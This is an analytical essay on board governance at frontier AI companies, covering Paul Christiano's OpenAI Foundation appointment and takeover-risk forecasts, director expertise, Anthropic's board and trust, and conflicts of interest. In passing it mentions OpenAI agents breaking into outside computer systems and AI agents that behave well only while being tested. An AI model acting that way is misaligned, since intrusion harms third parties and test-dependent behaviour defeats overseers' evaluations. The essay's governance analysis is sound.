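The OpenAI Foundation appointed the second researcher, Paul Christiano, to its board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. Earlier, at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its further training. Companies used the method to turn raw language models into usable chatbots. After leaving in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He stayed on as an adviser when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

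Christiano also has a history with Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. He was one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in September 2023. He stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job, about a month before Anthropic announced the first director the trust had elected. The OpenAI Foundation should have mentioned the trusteeship in its announcement but left it out. The tie is weak, however, because trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and whatever he learned there is more than two years old.

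His government work may be more sensitive. His recusals there apply only to his future work, and he still knows what he learned about OpenAI's competitors before them.

#### His reasons and his forecasts

Christiano wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". A company can slow its own development when necessary, share evidence about risks and work towards common standards, but he thinks reaching an acceptable level of risk would also require agreements within and between countries. He said that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked the public to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

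In a footnote, he put the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. Taken literally, these figures imply that he expected the risk to rise to about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. He said the figures expressed his subjective beliefs and were not based on a precise model.

Two months later Christiano's public estimates were higher. He gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk, in Toronto from 9 November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes long passages from the first lecture, and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports another of his estimates. He gave a further estimate on a podcast the following week, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

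| Date in 2026 | What he was estimating | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% | Christiano |
| 9 September | The same | 3 years | 15% | Christiano |
| November lectures | AI takeover if developers go as fast as they can | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| November lectures | Misalignment ends normal life, including through collateral damage | 1 year | "maybe 20 percent" | Wilkins |
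| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% | Constantin |

The table exaggerates how much Christiano's estimates rose, because they are for different events. The coin flip assumes a reckless pace that he does not expect, and Wilkins mistakenly presents it as a forecast for the next year or so. Comparing the first row with the last is fairer, and the increase between them is probably real. Christiano told the Toronto audience that in two months he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50 per cent to about two thirds, based on low-confidence data, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He gave recent advances in mathematics as one reason for alarm. He also cited a test built from freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which the share of AI systems' work that was acceptable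 had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year.

#### The criticism, and the old agreement with OpenAI

Christiano's statement drew a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that working with the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with low integrity. The critic thought AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and took Christiano's appointment as a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly. The critic left the network of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, because Christiano's views had so much influence there.

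Others defended Christiano. One thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stayed independent. Another thought it unethical to do technical work for OpenAI but considered a seat on the safety committee defensible, and trusted him to resign and explain why if the seat proved useless.

OpenAI used to have departing employees sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman that employees who criticised OpenAI stood to lose all their vested equity.

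*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written while Christiano was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, had already listed him among the people who might be bound by a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. It argued that the public could hardly trust officials to evaluate AI companies if those officials were legally barred from criticising one of them. OpenAI had promised in May 2024 to release former employees from one-sided agreements, but another post, *OpenAI fallout*, questioned whether everyone had received the message. Piper later wrote that she was quite confident the company had widely withdrawn the agreements.

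Christiano replied that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly, and he gave a timeline and analysis of how that had happened. He said he owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and owns none now. He also disagreed with his critics about what the agreement meant legally and in practice. One commenter found his explanation "pretty reasonable".

His answer about equity deals with the worst suspicion, that he kept quiet as a public official because he feared losing money. It does not explain why he did not tell the public about the agreement until September 2026. The critics were right to press him on this, because an official who evaluates AI companies should disclose such a promise on taking the job, even if he considers it unenforceable.

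#### Did joining silence him?

Some commenters said Christiano was writing more softly than he would have if he were not a director. If so, the effect did not last long. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reports that he told an audience in Toronto that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. On the podcast he said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Few sitting directors of any company talk like this. By contrast, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kolter had not commented publicly by mid-September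 on the incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems.

But Constantin notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and did not say where anyone at OpenAI stands on a pause. Directors owe the company confidentiality, so the appointment is more likely to limit what he can reveal than what he can forecast. He seems aware of this problem. According to Infobae, he complained in Toronto that companies hold the key information, and said that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his own, but could not publish the results. He may now have similar evidence about OpenAI that he cannot publish.

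Wilkins asks why anyone who believes AI could wipe out humanity would sit on the board of a company that builds it. Christiano's answer depends on a prediction that OpenAI will act differently because he is there. The public cannot easily test this prediction, because from outside, a committee that quietly persuades managers to fix a model looks the same as one that does nothing. A halted launch or a resignation with stated reasons would be much better evidence.

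### When experts favour risk

Specialists may also share the assumptions of the industry they oversee. Christiano helped invent the method behind modern chatbots, and METR, one of the assessors OpenAI has just hired, began as a project of the centre he founded. OpenAI is unlikely to offer a board seat to a researcher who thinks nobody should build such systems, and that researcher would probably decline it. The experts on a board will therefore tend to be more sympathetic to building AI than the field as a whole, even when they are as worried as Christiano.

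The most worrying evidence comes from banks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared US bank holding companies before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis, by both balance-sheet and share-price measures. These banks performed slightly better in the good years and much worse in the crisis. The researchers tested whether powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, and found that this did not explain the result. They concluded that the experts had supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

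The study is observational, so banks that already wanted to take risks may have chosen directors with financial expertise. It also concerns expertise in finance, which includes knowing how to take risks profitably. The closest equivalent on an AI company's board would be a director who is good at building and selling AI. The finding gives much more reason to be cautious about that director than about a researcher who studies catastrophic failures. The two kinds of knowledge do overlap, since training models with human feedback made them better behaved and also far easier to sell. A board that wants caution therefore has to ask what a candidate would use their expertise for.

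After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators required the risk committee of a large bank to include at least one person with experience of identifying, assessing and managing risk at large, complex financial firms. An AI company could easily adopt a similar rule, but it would have trouble finding a qualified director because nobody has long experience of managing the risks of frontier models. The rule has not always worked for banks either. Silicon Valley Bank was subject to it and failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks.

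### Hospitals and Boeing

Hospital boards are a useful comparison for AI boards because most of their members are not doctors, yet they must oversee technical work that can kill people. *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed the board chairs of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 US hospitals. Fewer than half of the boards counted quality of care among their top two priorities, and only a minority had received training in it. Among hospitals that scored low on standard measures of treatment, 58 per cent of chairs thought their hospital was better than the typical one, and none thought it was worse.

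This is good evidence that directors can be badly wrong about safety in their own organisation without knowing it. Chairs of high-scoring hospitals reported that their boards paid more attention to quality and had more expertise in it, but they were describing their own boards, and good hospitals may attract better directors. Tsai and colleagues (2015) also surveyed front-line management in US and English hospitals. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it better, and hospitals with better management gave better care. This suggests that boards could affect patients through managers, although the study cannot establish which came first.

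Both studies cover what boards do more than who sits on them. A lay board that reviews infection rates at every meeting may do better than a board of surgeons that never does. This applies only partly to AI companies, because hospitals treat thousands of patients a year and have agreed measures of success. An AI company's directors could review test scores every month and still have no reliable measure of the chance of a catastrophe, which is part of why they need expertise.

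Boeing is the closest case to a frontier AI company because it sells a complicated product whose rare failures kill many people at once. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Boeing's board had directors with aviation experience, including David Calhoun, who had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines.

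Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors in Delaware, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had not discussed it regularly, and that managers had no standing duty to report safety problems to the directors. Zurn had to accept those allegations as true at that stage. The directors' insurers settled for $237.5 million before trial, so no court decided whether the directors were liable. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to add another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

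By then Boeing had changed its board considerably. In 2019 it created an aerospace safety committee and appointed John Richardson, an admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 2021 it added David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's aviation business, and Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot. Then in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing and that nobody had properly recorded the work in which they were removed.

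Nobody can know how many failures the new directors prevented, if any, so one accident does not prove that they achieved nothing. But even a highly experienced aviation director could not have noticed the missing bolts from a boardroom, because the factory had no record of removing them. Kolter and Christiano would be in the same position if an engineer at OpenAI skipped a safety test and left no record of it.

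## Choosing directors for governance maturity

Satya Nadella wanted OpenAI's new directors to have "maturity" but did not define it. Almost anyone who has held a senior post can claim to be mature, so maturity is a useful criterion only if someone can check it against a candidate's record. It can be divided fairly well into six skills. The dismissal of Sam Altman is a useful test of them because the directors had the legal right to dismiss him, yet he returned as CEO.

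### Six skills and the 2023 dismissal

One skill directors need is reviewing a chief executive and arranging the succession. A competent board reviews its chief executive in writing every year. If OpenAI's directors had written to Altman after the ChatGPT launch that they expected notice of every release, he would have broken a clear instruction by not telling them about a later one. To replace him, they also needed a successor who knew and accepted their reasons. Mira Murati did not know the reasons, and within two days she was pressing for Altman's return. Candidates who claim this skill should be able to name a chief executive they replaced and explain how they kept the successor in place.

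Directors also have to document their grounds for removing a CEO. Ilya Sutskever's file of Slack messages was too long to persuade anyone quickly. The board needed a short list of findings with the proof for each, in a version that staff could read. Altman's disputed claim about GPT-4's safety approvals would have been a good first item. Helen Toner had checked the paperwork herself, so the board could probably have described this episode without exposing Murati as a source.

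A company's own lawyers usually work with the managers the board may want to remove, so directors need to know how to use independent counsel. OpenAI's directors did take legal advice, and Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that they told almost nobody except their legal team in advance, because Altman would have fought back as soon as he suspected anything. That fear was reasonable, but the secrecy meant nobody put the allegations to him before the vote. A more experienced director might have proposed placing Altman on leave for a month while an outside firm investigated. Staff might have rebelled anyway, but an inquiry would have been harder for them to oppose than an unexplained dismissal.

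Preparing staff and investors for a shock mostly means anticipating their first questions. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a very high price, so they would ask what would happen to the sale. Microsoft would ask who was in charge. An earlier call to Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, might have secured a promise to keep supplying computing power, but he might also have warned Altman.

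Experience with regulators would have mattered less that weekend. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's charity, and the directors could have put the allegations on record outside the company by giving them a confidential account of what they had found about the safety reviews. Someone used to regulators would also have expected the public statement about Altman's candour to draw the attention of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Wall Street Journal reported that by February 2024 the commission was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors.

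The last skill is chairing an audit or risk committee. The chair meets the auditors and the head of risk without the chief executive, and makes sure directors and officers declare their business interests every year. OpenAI's directors learned of Altman's start-up fund and of the GPT-4 test in India only by chance. An annual declaration should have revealed the fund, and regular private meetings with the safety reviewers would probably have revealed the test. Of the six skills, this one does the most to make dismissing a chief executive unnecessary, because he gains little by misleading directors who hear from his subordinates every month.

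### Making a correct decision hold

The case for putting these skills first is that a board has no staff of its own to carry out its orders. Employees and investors decide within days whether to support a decision, based on what they have been told, and its opponents start trying to reverse it at once. A board that has prepared no explanation and no successor will therefore probably lose, even if it is right about the danger. The directors who made the decision are then likely to lose their seats.

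Fortune (2026) reports on a paper which argues that this happened at OpenAI. The paper notes that Altman is still there and the directors who cared about safety are gone, and concludes that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety." That conclusion is a little too strong, because two safety researchers have since joined the board and nobody knows what Altman would have done if the old directors had kept quiet. But the failed dismissal did remove the people most likely to object the next time.

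The same reasoning applies to a pause in training. Customers have contracts, suppliers want payment and employees hold shares, so the board must be able to explain to each of them why the pause is necessary and what would end it.

Not every director needs all six skills. A board can hire law firms and crisis advisers within a day to provide most of them, much as it can hire outside assessors for technical testing. But someone on the board has to know to call them before the vote, and one or two directors who have been through a crisis are probably enough for that. Even good preparation might not have been enough in 2023, given the money OpenAI's staff stood to lose.

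### The directors Anthropic chose

Anthropic is the best example of what happens when a company selects directors for governance experience. In May 2024, its Long-Term Benefit Trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent. He left the board on 22 May 2026.

Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, said Hastings was appointed for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. He had also served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg.

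Reed Hastings has an unusually good record on succession. In the late 1990s he persuaded Marc Randolph, Netflix's co-founder and first chief executive, to hand him the job, and Randolph stayed on as president. In 2023 Hastings passed it to two successors he had prepared for years. He is now Anthropic's lead independent director, a role that normally includes convening the outside directors without the executives. The role matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because Daniela Amodei chairs the board and her brother Dario is chief executive. If the directors had to discuss dismissing him, Hastings would be the natural person to run the meeting.

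Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. In Anthropic's announcement (2026), Daniela Amodei said he had helped organisations get technology, public service and governance right "when the stakes are highest". Liddell has also worked on several presidential transitions and written a book about them, so he has thought more than most executives about how to replace a leader without chaos.

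Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, followed on 14 April 2026. According to Anthropic, Shah said Narasimhan had spent his career "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly", and Daniela Amodei praised his experience of getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale.

It is unclear whether the trust elected Liddell. Anthropic said in its announcements that the trust had elected Hastings and Narasimhan, but it did not say this about Liddell. When Narasimhan joined, the company said that the trust's appointees now formed a majority of the seven directors. That requires four people, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are only three. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston first took Liddell to be the fourth, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, in which case the trust's majority at that point depended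 on her.

Between them, these three directors cover the six skills well. Liddell knows accounts and investors, Narasimhan knows regulators, and Hastings knows succession. Their public records provide much less evidence about whether they would stop a product that was making money.

### The trustees who choose them

The trust had four members in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The table also includes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who left in August.

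| Trustee | Background | Joined | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023, among the first five | Anthropic's board said it sought people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Anthropic cited his knowledge of national security |
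| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | Shah cited his background in law, governance and international affairs (Anthropic) |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Shah cited his independence and judgement in the financial crisis (Anthropic) |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 | Daniela Amodei cited his willingness to follow evidence against prevailing opinion (Kahn) |

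These reasons come from the people who made or welcomed the appointments, and they leave out who else was considered. Cuéllar's departure is more revealing because he was supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic as a trustee, then moved straight into a senior job there as its first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to please management, even if he can't own shares, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar favored Anthropic to get his. A waiting period of a year or two before trustees can join the company would help.

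### The missing safety specialist

Mowshowitz wrote after reading the prospectus that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." He is right. The October prospectus said the trustees were intended to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept that wording on 17 November. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. Stubbs comes closest to AI safety, since he advises the US government on defence science and has written about whether AI-assisted research is reproducible, but AI safety is not his field.

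The trust used to have more of this knowledge. Two of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny (the head of the research organisation RAND), had worked on risks from advanced AI. Both had left by spring 2024. Kingston thinks the later trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well, but loss of control less well.

An experienced executive may take AI risk seriously, though people who distrust such executives often assume they have no view on it. Kingston points out that Bernanke, for example, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. But taking the danger seriously does not enable a trustee to tell a good alignment researcher from a merely confident one. The trust still had a vacancy in October, and an AI safety researcher would be the obvious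 choice to fill it.

The shortage matters more on the board's safety and risk committee, whose only members in the October prospectus were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to Reuters. The best reply to Mowshowitz's criticism is that running a regulated drug company is itself safety experience. Drug companies test a product in stages, exposing more people at each one. In many large trials, an independent committee sees the results before the company does and can recommend stopping. Narasimhan ran drug development at Novartis before he became chief executive, so he knows why the team that hopes to sell a product should not decide whether the evidence is good enough.

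Narasimhan's experience is relevant, but his record needs a closer look than the announcement gave it. In March 2019 a Novartis subsidiary learned that some of its animal-test data for Zolgensma, a gene therapy, had been manipulated. US regulators approved the treatment in May, and the company didn't tell them about the data until the end of June. Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation first and denied timing the disclosure around the approval. The regulators kept Zolgensma on the market because they still trusted the evidence from human trials. Narasimhan later promised to report credible allegations of this kind within five business days.

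Safety committees exist to get that kind of news out quickly, even when it might delay a launch. Narasimhan may be a better choice because he learned this in public, but the trustees should have asked him about it.

The comparison with medicine also fails where AI is most dangerous, because an AI agent, unlike a drug, may behave well only while developers are testing it. Drug companies must also convince a regulator before they sell anything, and Narasimhan has spent his career under that check. At Anthropic, his committee has to supply much more of the caution itself. He could do this well alongside an alignment researcher, but the committee's only other member is a former finance chief.

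### Deference to founders

Experienced executives may also defer to a founder who has made shareholders rich. Hastings sat on Facebook's board from 2011 to 2019, while Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholder votes. Shareholders later sued Zuckerberg and several current and former directors, including Hastings, over the company's failures to protect users' privacy. The defendants settled in July 2025, just after the trial began, so no court decided whether Hastings had done enough. The trust can at least stop Anthropic's founders from removing the directors it elects, a protection Hastings did not have at Facebook.

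Theranos is the best-known case of eminent directors failing to stop a founder. Elizabeth Holmes started the company in 2003 and claimed that its machines could run many laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 its directors included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger; a former defence secretary, William Perry; the retired general James Mattis; and Richard Kovacevich, who had run the bank Wells Fargo. Two directors had medical training, but none was known for work on blood testing. The machines never worked as Holmes claimed, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

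One of these directors, Shultz, did receive a warning. In 2014 his grandson Tyler, who had worked at Theranos, told him that the company was concealing unreliable results, but Shultz believed Holmes. A director who understood laboratory testing could have asked to compare the machines' results with those of an ordinary laboratory, rather than choosing whom to believe.

An earlier episode is stronger evidence that governance experience is not enough. In 2008, according to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), two managers warned a director that Holmes was giving the board unrealistic revenue forecasts. The board, then made up largely of investors and business executives, decided to replace her. They called her in to tell her, but she changed their minds within about two hours, and both managers soon lost their jobs. The directors didn't need to understand blood testing to see that the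 forecasts were wrong, and they had enough experience to reach the right decision, but they did not stick to it.

At the end of 2013, Holmes gave herself more than 99 per cent of the votes, which made it nearly impossible for the board to fire her. Shultz and the other famous directors had joined before then, but Tyler's warning came afterwards. Theranos is therefore imperfect evidence that a technical director would have saved the company. Such a director could still have resigned and said why, which might have warned patients and investors sooner.

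Investors may also call directors mature because they expect them to cause no trouble. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after Altman's return, OpenAI began to build a board that seemed better suited to a fast-growing company than to a laboratory worried about dangerous AI. Anthropic's investors and customers had wanted reassurance the weekend after Altman was fired, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that stability was a key aim, but that she could see a similar crisis at Anthropic.

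Hadfield's answer is more reassuring for anyone worried about safety. If directors could never dismiss a chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors, their main power would be useless when it matters most. It is useful to ask candidates when they last supported a decision that cost shareholders a lot of money. A candidate who has served on boards for thirty years and can't give an example probably tends to go along with others and lacks governance maturity.

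### Outside directors and busy directors

Research on ordinary companies gives only modest support to the belief that outside directors improve results. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) compared the make-up of boards at 934 of the largest US companies in 1991 with the companies' profitability, share returns and other measures between 1985 and 1995. Companies that did badly tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did no better afterwards.

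Later studies found ways to separate cause from effect. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, looked at sudden deaths, which are unrelated to company performance. Share prices fell by 0.85 per cent on average when an independent director died, so investors evidently valued these directors.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studies companies that US rules forced to add outside directors in the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not, which may explain why Bhagat and Black found no overall effect. The finding is discouraging for AI companies, which are among the hardest businesses for an outsider to understand. Experienced directors at these companies need either technical colleagues or a lot of time to learn the business.

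Such directors often lack time. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) studied 508 large US industrial companies from 1989 to 1995 and called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, had lower market values relative to their assets, and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Independent but busy boards were no more likely to replace the chief executive in such cases than boards dominated by insiders. *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Hauser, 2018) supports the finding on profitability with a stronger design. When a merger abolished one of a director's other boards, the companies that director still served became more profitable.

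*Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2013) found that busy boards added value at newly listed companies, which need advice and contacts. The benefit was smallest at the largest, most established companies, where directors mainly have to monitor management. Anthropic is already very large and its directors' most important work is monitoring, so the warning about busy boards probably applies to it better than this exception does.

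These studies measure profits, share prices or the replacement of chief executives, not whether a board prevented a disaster. They also count board seats rather than hours of work. By that count, Narasimhan could easily appear to have enough time for the board even though he runs Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies. The trustees would learn more by asking how many days he could give Anthropic if it had to halt a model in the same week that Novartis had to recall a drug.

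## Screening candidates for ties to competing companies

A candidate may have the right knowledge and enough time but also own shares in a rival or be married to someone who runs one. The board then has to choose a remedy, which could range from a promise of recusal to exclusion from the board. To choose sensibly, it first has to list the candidate's ties, identify whose competitor each one involves, and estimate how much harm each could do.

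### Listing the ties and estimating the harm

Jobs and board seats are usually public, but the candidate has to declare other ties: shares and options, stakes held through funds, consulting fees, research grants, job offers under discussion, contracts between the candidate's own business and a rival, the jobs of a spouse and close relatives, and any promise to a former employer to keep secrets or avoid criticism.

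Directors should repeat the declaration every year, because ties can form after an appointment. Adebayo Ogunlesi, chairman of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, joined OpenAI's board in January 2025 and was still on the Foundation's board in May 2026, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. In March 2025, Elon Musk's xAI entered an AI data-centre investment partnership that Ogunlesi's firm had helped to found. Nothing suggests that he did anything wrong, but a check at the time of his appointment could not have found this tie.

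A director with ties to a competitor might leak plans to it, deliberately or accidentally, or vote for whatever helps it. A director who hopes to work for the competitor, or needs its cooperation for research, might soften criticism of a bad practice that both companies share. A director who owns a business might steer the AI company's contracts towards it.

The size of the tie matters as much as its kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay at OpenAI would raise a rival's share price by 2 per cent. A director with $50,000 of the rival's shares in a pension fund would gain $1,000, while one with $10 million would gain $200,000. Only the second director would have a serious financial reason to vote for the delay. Almost every experienced executive owns some Alphabet and Microsoft shares through a fund, so a rule against any stake would leave hardly anyone to appoint.

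### What each remedy can fix

Excluding a candidate prevents all of these harms and is easy to enforce, but the company loses everything the candidate would have contributed. Exclusion is right for a current executive or director of a rival, who owes the rival loyalty on the same questions the board would discuss.

Selling a stake in a competitor removes a candidate's financial motive to favor it and lets the candidate join the board, but the candidate still has friends there and knowledge of the company. Selling can also be expensive because of tax. US government officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can often defer the tax, but company directors can't. Shares in private companies may be hard to sell at all, though Anthropic's stock market listing has made selling easier for its shareholders.

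A waiting period works best for ties from past jobs, and doesn't resolve conflicts that come from a marriage or a shareholding. After a year or two, a former employee's knowledge of a rival's plans is mostly out of date, and they have little reason left to favor their old employer. Unfortunately, some of their technical knowledge goes out of date too. Paul Christiano had been away from Anthropic's trust for nearly two and a half years when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, although nobody had required him to wait.

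An observer has no vote to bias but hears nearly everything, so observer status is a poor remedy when the company fears leaks. It suits someone whose advice the board wants and whose vote it doesn't. (Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI raised legal questions that belong to the next chapter.)

Recusal lets a company keep a director who has a conflict of interest, because the director sits out only the decisions the conflict affects. It works well for a single contract, provided the remaining directors can judge the deal without the conflicted person's help. That is harder when the conflicted person is the chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified about a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had a financial interest. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that both men disclosed the interest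 and did not vote. Zilis still found the proposal "super out of left field", because Helion had not shown that it could produce energy at scale. The directors who did vote knew what their chief executive stood to gain, but they got most of their information from managers who worked for him.

Recusal fails when the conflict touches most of the agenda. Suppose, for illustration, that a board makes twenty important decisions a year. A director who owns part of one supplier might miss one or two of them. A director employed by a rival laboratory might miss seventeen, including those on releases, prices, computing power, research priorities, senior hires, safety thresholds and pauses, so the company would gain almost nothing from the appointment. The rival's employee would also learn something from the agenda alone, since being asked to leave for an unscheduled discussion of a launch strongly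 suggests that the launch is in trouble.

A director's recusal can change the outcome of a vote. Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, including Adam D'Angelo, whose company sold a chatbot app. If D'Angelo had recused himself because of the app, the dismissal would have had only three votes and would have failed, assuming it needed a majority of all directors in office.

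### The company's competitor and the investor's competitor

Satya Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon over ties to Microsoft's competitors. Such ties could hurt Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, perhaps because the director would want OpenAI to buy from another company. A director tied to one of OpenAI's own competitors could hurt OpenAI itself, by sharing its secrets or voting in the competitor's interest.

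The company may need to buy from another supplier. In 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and a former head of Google Cloud would have known better than almost anyone what a fair price was and how to bargain for it. GeekWire reported that by May 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI had amended their partnership to let OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud provider. A director whom Microsoft disliked for her ties to another cloud company might have helped OpenAI get those terms sooner.

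Microsoft did not object to everyone who had worked for its competitors. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, which competes with Microsoft in business software, became OpenAI's chair. Investors' interests also change. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A connection to Microsoft had counted in a candidate's favour two years earlier, but it now also tied him to an investor in that rival.

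An investor has a fair complaint if its secrets reach the board. Microsoft's plans for new data centres, for instance, would interest any rival cloud company. But a director with ties to such a rival could protect those plans by recusing themselves from the few items that contain them, so the company need not give up a good director.

A ban on candidates with ties to investors' competitors would work badly at a company like Anthropic, because two of its large investors, Amazon and Google, compete with each other. The ban would exclude people connected to either. Anthropic has issued non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", which stops those partners from voting on directors. A partner that also supplies computing power can still tell the company what it wants.

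### OpenAI's directors, case by case

OpenAI has had more conflicts of interest from directors' ties to competitors than any other frontier AI company whose directors are publicly known in as much detail, and it has handled them in very different ways.

| Director | Tie | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Ran Tesla, which was developing AI for its cars | Left the board, but stayed as donor and adviser | February 2018 |
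| Holden Karnofsky | Married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic | Resigned | Autumn 2021 |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founded Inflection AI and invested in other AI companies | Resigned | January 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Worked for Musk and had children with him | Stayed after disclosing the children in 2022, then resigned | March 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, which owns the chatbot app Poe | Stayed | Director since April 2018 |
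| Bret Taylor | Co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents | Stayed and promised to recuse himself | February 2024 |
| Zico Kolter | Co-founded Gray Swan, which tests models for several developers | Joined with the tie in place | August 2024 |

Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI's board looked like a standard remedy for a conflict of interest. OpenAI explained that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that he would continue to donate to OpenAI and advise it.

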